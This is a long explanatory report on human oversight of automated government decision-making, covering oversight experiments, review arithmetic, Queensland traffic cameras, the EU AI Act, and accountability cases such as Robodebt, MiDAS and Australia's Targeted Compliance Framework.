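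*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2024) describes a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could return borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models took account of gender and nationality, and the "fair" models did not.

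The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had done. Of the participants, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model, and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

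The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

But the biased advice still changed the results. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair models, and professionals discriminated against women when they used the generic models, which favoured men. Nationality bias persisted with the fair models. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion. It also shows that a low rate of agreement with the computer is a poor sign of safety, because advice that consistently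 pushes reviewers slightly in one direction can affect the overall outcome even if they often disagree with individual recommendations.

Research on judges gives mixed results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies on algorithms in court, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm, which an average for all reviewers would hide. Adding information to a model improved its predictions of the better judges' decisions and worsened its predictions of the weaker judges' decisions, so the better judges may have been using facts that the others ignored.

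### What laboratory tasks leave out

Choosing between 12 pairs of invented or anonymous applicants in an experiment differs from clearing a backlog of benefit cases. Experiments usually show participants all the information they can use on one screen. An official can ask for a payslip, but may have 40 other files to close that day. Officials who have seen the system be right 200 times in a row may stop looking carefully, and a half-hour experiment can't show this.

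Access to better evidence should make officials more accurate than experimental subjects, while fatigue and targets should make them less accurate. Experiments can show that a particular screen or instruction changes people's choices, but an agency can't use the 55 percent or 70 percent figure to predict results in its own caseload.

Studies of real caseloads are scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either theoretical or based on controlled studies with artificial tasks. Newer work on public services has not filled the gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), for example, argues that oversight depends on which of a system's outputs reach the reviewers, but its experiment tested one model on one task and did not observe any reviewers' decisions. Still, if a system sends officials only the cases it marks as uncertain, they will never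 see the cases in which it was confident and wrong.

### What review does to 28,800 flags

Suppose officials review all 28,800 of the example agency's flags, of which 19,800 are wrong. They stop 60 percent of the wrong sanctions and 10 percent of the right ones.

They would stop 11,880 wrong sanctions and leave 7,920. They would also let 900 violators go and sanction the other 8,100. Call the number of correct flags R and the number of wrong flags W, and let s and k be the shares of wrong and right sanctions that the reviewers stop. Then:

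**Precision after review = R(1 − k) ÷ [R(1 − k) + W(1 − s)]**

With these numbers, precision is 8,100 ÷ 16,020, or about 51 percent, up from 31 percent. At 30 minutes a case, reviewing takes 14,400 hours, or about a year of full-time work for nine officials. At the £40 a case assumed earlier, stopping each wrongful sanction costs about £97.

| What the reviewers stop | Wrong sanctions left | Right sanctions left | Precision |
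|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19,800 | 9,000 | 31% |
| 44% of all cases, at random | About 11,000 | About 5,000 | 31% |
| 60% of the wrong, 10% of the right | 7,920 | 8,100 | 51% |
| 90% of the wrong, 10% of the right | 1,980 | 8,100 | 80% |

The reviewers in the second and third rows override the computer equally often, in 44 percent of cases, but those in the second row might as well be picking those cases at random. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six American systems and judges whether oversight is nominal by how often reviewers reject the computer's recommendations. That rate can expose reviewers who approve everything, but it can't show whether the others reject the right recommendations.

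Even useful reviewers may not stop enough wrong sanctions to reach the 75 percent threshold for suspending a payment in the earlier illustration. If they still let 10 percent of violators go, they would have to stop 86 percent of the wrong sanctions. HMRC's payroll check found 27 percent of the wrong matches in the pilot and 37 percent of the wrongful suspensions in the rollout. The check was a single search of one kind of record, so a fuller review should do better, but 60 percent is not a pessimistic assumption.

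### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

In the Australian state of Queensland, cameras photograph drivers, and an image-recognition system checks the photos for drivers holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* gives July 2021 as the start date. Since July 2025, a phone offence has carried a fine of A$1,209 and four demerit points, according to CarExpert's *Privacy concerns raised over unfair AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines*.

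Staff at the company that supplies the AI system examine each photograph it flags, and two people at the Queensland Revenue Office then review those the company sends on before any fine is issued. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the totals for 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI system | 208.4 million | |
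| Reviews by the company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued, including those later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

Queensland's human reviewers clearly did not approve everything the AI system picked out. The company's staff rejected about 95 percent of what reached them, and the revenue office dropped a further 23,000 potential offences. If every photograph the system picked out had led to a fine, Queensland would have issued about 24 times as many fines as it did, although this comparison is rough because the system can assess the same photograph more than once.

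Checking these photographs suits human reviewers unusually well because the photograph is itself the evidence, and a person can often see within seconds that a supposed phone is a wallet. At ten seconds each, 2.7 million photographs would take 7,500 hours, about half the time the example agency needs for 28,800 benefit cases. The AI system mainly discards the 98.7 percent of assessments that are unlikely to show an offence, and people decide what to do about the rest.

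The figures don't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. A photograph would not show, for instance, that a passenger had a medical reason for not wearing a seatbelt. Drivers can contest a fine in court, and the transport department checks each week whether the AI system's results agree with human assessments. The Queensland Audit Office nevertheless criticised the department for not carrying out a full ethical risk assessment of the programme, and the department agreed to improve its arrangements.

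### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers most need independent evidence. Suppose that 13,200 of the example agency's 19,800 innocent people have a payroll record that would clear them, and the other 6,600 are carers or self-employed people who have none. Officials who search only the payroll and find 90 percent of the available records will stop 11,880 wrong sanctions, or 60 percent of the total. All 6,600 people without a record will still lose their payments. A second official who repeats the search with the same success rate will stop only 1,188 more wrong sanctions, leaving 6,732. If each official instead had an independent 60 percent chance of spotting any error, only 3,168 would remain. The agency would do better to ask the remaining people for other evidence than to pay for another search.

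Reviewers also need enough time to use the evidence. If the example agency allowed three minutes a case, reviews would take 1,440 hours instead of 14,400, but nobody would have time to telephone an employer. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that officials may rubber-stamp a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise, or because they want to limit their own responsibility.

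That last motive becomes stronger if disagreement is risky. Avola is a decision-support tool and, according to its entry in a public algorithm register, caseworkers make the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a participant from a civil-society organisation pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions caseworkers work in. They might be short of time, and might have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation to quality-control staff. The participant raised this as a possible problem, not as a finding about how often it happens. If only disagreement requires a written report, caseworkers save time by agreeing. An agency can remove the difference by requiring a short reason either way, and by never ranking staff on how often they confirm the system's flags.

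Finding an error protects no one unless the reviewer also has the formal authority to act on it. Australia's home care assessors lacked that authority because they could not override the formula. A reviewer must be able to stop a sanction without first persuading the department that runs the system.

Some designs help reviewers think before they see the algorithm's answer. Green considers it promising to have them make a preliminary decision first. For a sanction, the official could read the claimant's evidence and record whether it shows a violation before seeing the flag. This would not work in every office, because the official usually knows the case was flagged. Mixing in some unflagged cases would make the flag harder to guess.

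Reviewers can't improve if they never learn how their cases turned out. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about a lack of feedback on their own performance and the AI's, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. A benefits agency could send each reviewer the results of later appeals, but many mistakes would stay hidden because most wronged people do not appeal.

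To measure how many wrong flags reviewers catch, the agency needs test cases with known answers, mixed into the ordinary work without telling the reviewers which they are. If it inserts 200 cases in which the flag is known to be wrong and the reviewers stop 120 of them, their catch rate is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The agency also needs cases in which the flag is right, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every flag. The test cases should include people whose evidence is hard to find, because reviewers will appear much better than they are if the agency uses only cases that a payroll search had settled.

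### Could a second AI system do the checking?

A second AI system could read 28,800 files in hours without fatigue. This would not count as human review, but it might still stop some wrongful sanctions before an official had time to look at the cases.

A second system may repeat the first one's errors, because language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, as described earlier. In the payroll example, a second system that could see only payroll records would help the 6,600 carers and self-employed people as little as a second official would.

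*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a review process for SNAP, the American food benefit formerly known as food stamps. A caseworker makes a preliminary decision, a large language model checks it against the documents and the state's rules, and a person reviews anything the model flags before the decision is final. The simulation assumes that 80 percent of flags are real errors, that each flag takes five minutes to review, and that the reviewer corrects 80 percent of the real errors. Under those assumptions, reviewing 100 flags would take a little over eight hours and correct 64 errors.

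These are assumptions, not results from a benefits office. The simulation also assumes that a reviewer's chance of catching one error does not depend on whether they caught the others. This would not hold in an office where everyone misreads the same rule. The model could detect only certain kinds of error, such as wrongly entered data, and could not detect facts missing from the file.

However, the arrangement divides the work sensibly, because the second system looks for reasons to doubt a decision and a person resolves the doubt. An agency could go further and let the second system delay sanctions but never approve them. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for ranking households for humanitarian aid, sets a similar limit, which it calls a "queue-not-reject" rule, and cites Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair as reasons to make the rule compulsory.

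The agency can also use its test cases to measure how often both systems miss the same errors, which it needs to know before relying on the second system.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of these conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

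- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *AllotNet* notes that an amending regulation on AI, part of the Digital Omnibus, has moved the date to 2 December 2027.

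Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require an official to examine each benefit case before a sanction takes effect. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agency could comply with Article 14 by giving supervisors the means to monitor the system and the power to halt it, even if no one read most individual cases. Separate legal limits on fully automated decisions would still apply.

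The article also does not expressly require anyone to measure whether the overseers catch mistakes. It does mention automation bias, so Walter's 2023 complaint that the Act ignored human error in supervision goes too far, but people can be aware of a bias without overcoming it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory tests of oversight and described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The test cases described above would be one way to run such tests.

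The Act also covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes programs that carry out rules written entirely by people. Most systems that impose sanctions today are of that kind. Article 14 would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging formula.

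## Who is responsible, and which oversight roles are needed

A reviewer who misses a wrongful sanction is usually the last of several people who could have prevented it. Suppose a benefits agency cancels a woman's payments because its computer has no record of her return from a trip abroad. She came home by ferry, and the records cover only flights. A data office had supplied the records without mentioning the gap, and a contractor's programmer had treated the lack of a return record as proof that someone had emigrated. A manager had eliminated the letter that would have asked her about the trip. Finally, a clerk approved her cancellation in a batch of 5,000.

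Someone who asks who is responsible for this could mean any of four things:

- **Cause.** Whose actions led to the cancellation?
- **Blame.** Who knew, or should have known, that they were doing something wrong?
- **Liability.** Who has to pay for the harm?
- **Accountability.** Who has to explain what happened and see that it is put right?

All four people helped cause the cancellation. The manager is most to blame if a pilot had shown that many flagged claimants still lived in the country. The clerk may have had no way of knowing. The agency owes the woman her missing payments, but nobody is accountable for the error unless the agency has made somebody responsible for it.

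The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to answer for what happened. For example, the agency could repay this woman in full without looking for the other ferry passengers in the batch.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four ways computers make it harder to hold anyone to account. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, call them many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability.

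One of Nissenbaum's examples of the problem of many hands was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software had faults, the manufacturer had removed a mechanical safety lock and tested the machine poorly, and no one person's mistake explained the injuries. Responsibility for the cancelled payment is spread in the same way, and each person involved can truthfully say that somebody else could have stopped it.

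Adding people can make a check less reliable. Suppose one official knows that a check is their job and does it 90 percent of the time. A fault then gets through 10 percent of the time. If four officials share the job, and each does the check only 20 percent of the time because the others might do it, a fault gets through 41 percent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power).

An agency that expects its software to have bugs has more reason to look for them before it stops anyone's income, so bad luck is a poor excuse for a harmful error. In the woman's case, a bug wasn't even the cause, because the program did exactly what its designers intended.

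Staff may also tell her that the computer cancelled her payments. It did, but that answer doesn't identify anyone who can explain the decision. The law sometimes names someone without solving this problem, as with the officer's code on the Dutch inspection fines. Australian statutes often attribute a computer program's decisions to an office-holder. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) lists the usual choices as a minister, the head of the agency or the agency itself. But a department head who nominally makes 20,000 decisions in a week could not explain the one about her payments.

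Ownership without liability means that a software company keeps the rights to its product but accepts no responsibility for the harm the product causes. This matters most when a contractor runs the system.

### Is anyone to blame for what a model learns?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that there is a growing "responsibility gap". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he is concerned that people have less and less direct control over complex computer systems, which makes it harder to hold them responsible for the results.

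The ferry case has no such gap, because a person wrote the rule and could have foreseen the problem. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model learns the rule from data. Suppose a model detects that people who change banks shortly before a trip often emigrate, and it cancels the payments of a woman who had switched banks for a better interest rate. Nobody chose that rule, and perhaps nobody could have predicted this particular mistake.

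The agency's managers knew the model would make some mistakes and could have measured how many. They decided to let it cancel payments without review. If they did so without measuring the error rate, they are to blame for that decision, even if nobody is to blame for what the model learned about bank accounts.

People should get their money back even when an error is nobody's fault. Strict liability, which Nissenbaum recommended for software sold to consumers, requires payment for harm whether or not anyone was careless. If it applied to sanctions, the government would pay each wrongly sanctioned person a fixed sum on top of the money they had lost. Taxpayers would fund these payments, but they also benefit from the money automation saves, and they can bear a loss more easily than a family without savings.

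Fixed compensation would also make the cost of wrongful suspensions visible in managers' accounts. HMRC wrongly suspended about 14,400 claimants. Compensating them at £100 each would have cost £1.44 million, more than the roughly £1.1 million cost of giving a month's warning, so HMRC would have had a financial reason to write to claimants first.

### When the junior operator takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

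Nobody could have examined the woman's case while releasing 5,000 cancellations at once, but if the log records only whose account released the batch, investigators will go straight to the clerk. The log should also record who approved the rule, who accepted the data and who removed the letter.

Junior staff can also be at fault. If the woman had sent her ferry ticket and the clerk had ignored it, the clerk would deserve some of the blame. It is fair to judge each person by what they could have known and what they had the power to change.

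### Who paid in Michigan

Michigan's courts spent years deciding whether the people MiDAS had accused could claim damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2022, three benefit recipients sued on behalf of everyone in the same position, alleging that the agency had taken their property without due process. An earlier stage of the case concerned whether the three had filed in time. According to FindLaw, all but Karl Williams had.

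In July 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their rights under the Michigan constitution. The Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022) quotes Justice Megan Cavanagh's opinion that the state is then "liable for the harm it causes". *Michigan*, a guide from the Institute for Justice, a group of libertarian lawyers, lists two exceptions. Courts will not award damages if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy.

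The ruling allowed about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Three months later the state agreed to settle for US$20 million, on top of the refunds the agency had already made. Split equally among all 40,000, the settlement would have given each worker US$500, far less than the penalties, which ran to tens of thousands of dollars.

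In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, other claimants sued individual officials and companies that had worked on MiDAS. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to give the officials immunity from the due process claim, which let the case continue but did not decide whether any of them was at fault.

Suing officials brings back the problem of many hands, because a claimant must show what each official personally did, and dozens of people may have designed and run the system. Suing the state avoids this, since the claimant only has to show that the state committed the violation. But few Americans outside Michigan can count on this option. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that the US Supreme Court had just made it nearly impossible to claim damages directly under the federal constitution, so each state's courts must decide for themselves whether to allow damages claims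 against the state.

### Who answered for Robodebt

In Australia, the government paid the refunds and the settlement, and separate inquiries examined the conduct of individuals. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. They included Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. The commission could name them, but the law provided no penalty for officials who had already left.

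The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its inspector then found that its head, who knew one of the six, had not properly removed himself from the decision. An independent reviewer reopened the matter, which led to the 2026 findings against Withnell and Wilson. Those findings are not criminal convictions.

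Most of this blame went to senior officials, so Robodebt is not a simple example of a moral crumple zone. This was probably because the Royal Commission had the power to demand documents and question witnesses. An internal inquiry could have blamed only the staff who sent the letters. But the corruption findings came 11 years after the scheme began, too late to protect the people who received its debts. The threat of blame may make future officials more careful, but someone also has to look for errors while a system is running.

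### Eight roles

Each role in this table exists to stop or correct a kind of error that the others could miss.

| Role | Power | Information | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Stop the system and repay people | Error rates, complaints and all changes | Works for the agency, but with no bonus or budget tied to savings |
| Legal officer | Refuse to certify a rule | The law and a plain version of the program's rules | Only the agency's head can overrule a refusal, in writing |
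| Case reviewer | Cancel a sanction | The evidence in the case and the reason for the flag | No target for confirming sanctions |
| Appeal body | Replace the decision | The data, the rule and any new evidence | Separate from the agency |
| Internal auditor | Examine any case or change | Full access to the system | Does not report to the system owner |
| External auditor | Examine and publish | The same, plus the internal audits | Parliament appoints and pays |
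| Ombudsman | Investigate without waiting for a complaint | Complaints and direct access to records | Reports to parliament |
| Minister | Suspend the system or propose a new law | Warnings as well as advice in favour | Answers to parliament |

The system owner is a named official who answers for whether the system is lawful and how well it works. This person should be senior enough to switch it off, because an owner without that power would take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. They should also work closely enough with the system to understand it, which usually rules out the head of a large department.

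Robodebt launched despite a legal warning in 2014, which shows why a legal officer needs a veto. If the scheme had needed a signed legal certificate, the department would have had to find a lawyer willing to sign, though it might have found one if it was determined enough. Sending every refusal to the external auditor would make it harder to seek a more favourable opinion from another lawyer.

Case reviewers need evidence and time, as the experiments and the HMRC figures suggested. Appeal bodies need the power to make a new decision. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper by an independent MP, reports that reviewers in Australia's home care system could only reassess the person and enter the answers into the same tool again. Chaney expected the same limit in the NDIS, even for the Administrative Review Tribunal, and reported that a review could take up to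 90 days. If the tool is at fault, the person may wait that long and get the same wrong result. iTnews reports that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review of its home care classifications.

The government's NDIS bill would weaken internal review further. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), it would replace the usual check by a more senior officer with a power for the agency's chief executive to intervene when they see fit. If the law also treats the automated decision as the chief executive's own, only the person who officially made the decision could correct it. Earlier guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) suggested that agencies consider not automating review functions at all, which would be a much better rule.

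An independent ombudsman can still fail by relying on an agency's account of itself, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman did in 2017 when officials misled him about Robodebt. The Ombudsman Act now includes powers to enter premises, examine witnesses and obtain documents remotely (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). After the Royal Commission, the government also proposed legally requiring officials to assist investigators. According to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*, withholding reasonable help from the Ombudsman would be an offence, unless access would put the security of the records at unacceptable risk.

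With direct access in 2017, investigators could have drawn their own sample of debts and compared averaged income with payslips. They could have repeated the department's 2014 analysis without knowing about it. This work takes staff, but the government set aside only A$2.3 million over four years, to expand the Ombudsman's complaints team.

Having eight roles could recreate the problem of many hands if everyone signs the same approval form and relies on the others. The risk is smaller if the system owner answers for the whole system and cannot use anyone else's approval as a defence. The system could not launch without a legal officer's certificate, but the owner would still have to answer for it if the rule turned out to be wrong.

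### Who can stop it, and who can repay everyone

Most of these people can correct one case at a time. Powers vary between countries, but the usual pattern is this:

| Who | Can they stop the system? | Can they order refunds for people who never complained? |
|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | No, only the sanction under review | No |
| Appeal body | Rarely | Rarely |
| Court | Often, by ruling that the rule is unlawful | Sometimes, in a class action |
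| Auditor or ombudsman | They can recommend it | They can recommend it |
| System owner | Only if the agency gives them the power | Only if they control the money |
| Minister | Usually | Usually, if parliament has provided the funds |

The people most likely to discover a fault often lack the power to fix it for everyone, and those who can fix it may have promised savings from the system. For example, the Australian tribunal that rejected income averaging in March 2017 could help only the recipient whose case it was hearing.

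One solution is to require the system owner to act when an appeal body or auditor finds a fault in a rule or in shared data. The owner would have to suspend that rule, search the records for everyone it affected and repay them without waiting for applications. The owner could ask a court to lift the suspension, but would have to show that the finding was wrong.

An agency repays much more when it searches for the people affected by an error than when it invites them to claim. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly takes £117 from each of 5,000 families, or £585,000 in total. If the agency announces the fault and asks people to apply, and 30 percent do, it repays £175,500 and keeps £409,500. The families who don't apply are likely to include many who never answered the original letter.

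An automatic duty to suspend a rule also has a drawback, because a tribunal can be mistaken, and suspending a sound rule would let some violators keep money they owe. But if a court restores the rule, the agency can usually recover the debt a few months later. An exception would be reasonable for sanctions that protect people from immediate danger, such as suspending an unsafe driver's licence.

### When a contractor runs the system

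Agencies often buy these systems from companies. If a contract lets the company refuse access to the code and logs, neither the system owner nor the auditors can do their jobs. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse auditors access, because they can examine the code in confidence. European companies must likewise show their secrets to a court or data protection authority. The best time to insist on access is before signing, while the company still wants the contract. The UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, introduced in the House of Lords, includes a ban on buying systems that cannot be scrutinised.

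Contracts also determine who is liable for mistakes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the British parliament, criticises large AI developers for passing liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent harm, and points out that users often have less power and information than developers.

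That argument is weaker when the user is a national government, because a government can set terms and decide whether a flag leads to a letter or a cancellation. The agency should therefore be liable to the person it sanctioned. It can then recover the money from the company if the company broke the contract. Otherwise the woman who came home by ferry would have to work out whether the data office, the programmer or the manager was at fault before she could claim compensation.

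Payment by results creates a further problem because it can give the companies that review requests a financial reason to refuse them. In January 2026 Medicare, the American health programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as knee surgery for arthritis, before Medicare pays. The federal agency that runs Medicare pays each company a share of the spending it prevents, adjusted for the quality of its work. WISeR does not refuse treatment automatically, because a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, but the companies that supply the clinicians earn more when Medicare spends less.

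The incentive is easy to calculate. Let f be the company's fee for a refusal, and p the chance that somebody discovers a wrongful one. On discovery, the company loses the fee and pays a penalty, P. Wrongful refusals lose the company money only if:

**p × P > (1 − p) × f**

or, after dividing both sides by p:

**P > f × (1 − p) ÷ p**

In the earlier appeals example, 5 percent of wronged people appealed and 60 percent of those won, so p was 3 percent and the penalty would have to be more than 32 times the fee. If auditors also re-decided a random tenth of all refusals and found every error among them, p would rise to 12.7 percent, and a penalty of about seven times the fee would be enough.

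Few companies would deliberately refuse valid requests, but the formula also rewards carelessness, because a company loses fees when it finds and fixes its own wrongful refusals. Paying a flat fee for each case removes this incentive. A flat fee may encourage companies to rush, but an agency can detect rushing more easily than a bias towards refusal that saves the agency money.

Agencies can have the same conflict of interest without a contractor, as Human Services did once it had promised savings from Robodebt.

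### Finland's responsible officials

Finnish law is based on the idea that a person must answer for every exercise of public power. Under section 118 of the constitution, officials are responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and anyone whose rights they violate can demand punishment and compensation. This works well when an official signs each decision, but when a program makes the decision, it is unclear whom to accuse. In 2019 the parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected to a plan for automated immigration decisions partly for this reason.

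The legislation that took effect in 2023 moves responsibility to an earlier stage, when officials approve an automated procedure. The authority must formally decide to use the procedure, and must document its rules and who is responsible for them. Those who approve the procedure answer for it as officials. In the ferry case, investigators could start with the official who approved the 12-week rule and turn to the clerk later.

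This covers much of the work of the system owner and the legal officer. Its weakness is that officials who face punishment for an error may be slow to report it. Finland partly makes up for this by having an official reconsider decisions free of charge, but only for people who ask.

### Australia's bill and the government's framework

In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Chaney told parliament the government had accepted both recommendations but implemented neither. On 7 September 2026 she introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill.

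The bill covers significant automated action by federal bodies. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), on an independent site that tracks the Australian parliament, it would:

- generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions
- require a risk assessment before an agency automates a decision
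- give people notice and a meaningful explanation
- require that people can override high-risk systems
- create a public register of systems
- give the Commonwealth Ombudsman the job of reviewing and auditing them

Chaney's policy paper gives cancelling a welfare payment as an example of high risk. It calls for one person to be accountable for how each high-risk system works, and for external reviewers who can remake a decision by hand. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, her proposals would cover simple formulas such as income averaging. The paper's most important gap is that it does not propose a duty to find and repay everyone affected by a faulty rule.

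Kate Chaney MP wants one standard for every agency, and recent changes to home care show why. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the funding tool, and the government then allowed overrides. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), her statement on the day she introduced her own bill, Chaney complains that assessors can override only results that are "clearly incorrect", and only in aged care. An assessor who thinks a result is probably wrong may still have to accept it.

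The Attorney-General's Department is developing the government's own framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, which the industry minister described as a code of practice for the whole public service, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. The department closed its public consultation in January 2025. By 5 November 2026 it had given no date for a draft, and Chaney's bill was still before the House of Representatives, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report. Private members' bills rarely become law in Australia without government support.

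A code of practice is easier to update than a statute, and a poorly drafted statute could slow down harmless automation such as automated medical rebates. But a person who receives a wrongful debt usually can't enforce a code of practice in court.

Any new legal duty will also need an enforcer with money and technical staff. Australian freedom of information law already requires agencies to publish information about how they make decisions, but when the information commissioner's office looked at 23 agencies that were allowed to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use*. None had published a policy on it. Chaney would give the enforcement work to the Ombudsman, who already receives the complaints, while the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, wants compulsory audits and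 an independent body with its own powers to investigate. Either could work, provided its investigators can take data directly from an agency's systems.

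## Checks before launch and after every change

A legal officer's certificate protects people only while the software still matches the law. In April 2022 Australia changed one word of its social security law from "must" to "may", but the software that cancelled people's benefits kept following the old version for more than two years. This happened even though the officials who ran it had lawyers, regular tests and the example of Robodebt.

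### From "must" to "may"

The software was part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which since 2018 has penalised people on unemployment benefits who miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the penalties build up. Contracted job agencies record demerits, and a person with five enters a penalty zone unless an assessment finds that they could not manage the tasks. In that zone, a person loses one week's payment for the first missed task and two weeks' for the second. A third missed task ended the payment, and the person had to wait four weeks and then reapply. At the lowest rate the Ombudsman quotes, A$715.10 a fortnight, they lost about A$1,430 over those four weeks.

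An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded a failure without one, the computer cancelled the payment at once. This followed the law as long as it said that the agency "must" impose the penalty. After the change to "may", somebody also had to consider whether cancelling was the right response to this person's failure. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. The software had no step for this second question, and officials did not ask it either. (Whether a computer could lawfully answer it is a separate matter, discussed earlier.)

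The agencies unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times between April 2022 and July 2024, affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, but only 16 percent of the people using the employment service. A further 45 people lost their payments automatically after the head of the department ordered a pause, under a separate rule for people who fail to get back in touch with employment services.

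There were fewer than 40 unlawful decisions a month. Considering each one for half an hour would have taken officials less than 20 hours a month nationwide, so automating this step saved almost no staff time.

### Why nobody noticed

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) wrote the policy, and Services Australia carried it out. DEWR's policy team wanted the law to fit existing practice more closely, because officials sometimes cancelled a payment and restored it soon afterwards, once they had accepted an excuse. The team did not expect the new wording to change any process. It knew about the automation and assumed that DEWR's lawyers also knew how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the word "may" in the new wording would require. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support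 automation of decisions".

Services Australia came closest to finding the problem. In April 2021 its staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood the change would not affect Services Australia, and the Ombudsman found no sign of further questions. The bill went to parliament a month later and took effect the following April, which left more than ten months to re-examine the change.

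DEWR's routine tests could not have caught the error. They checked whether the software followed the department's business rules (its own instructions for the process), which still reflected the old law. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions without legal support, but its staff believed that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

The Ombudsman's guidance is that agencies should test a system against the legislation itself, and test it again each time they modify it. The initial test would have exposed the fault, but the advice to retest might not have, because nobody modified the system in 2022.

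### Ten months from the warning to the pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice on it, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations at the first warning, but concluded that it should have acted without delay once it had the draft.

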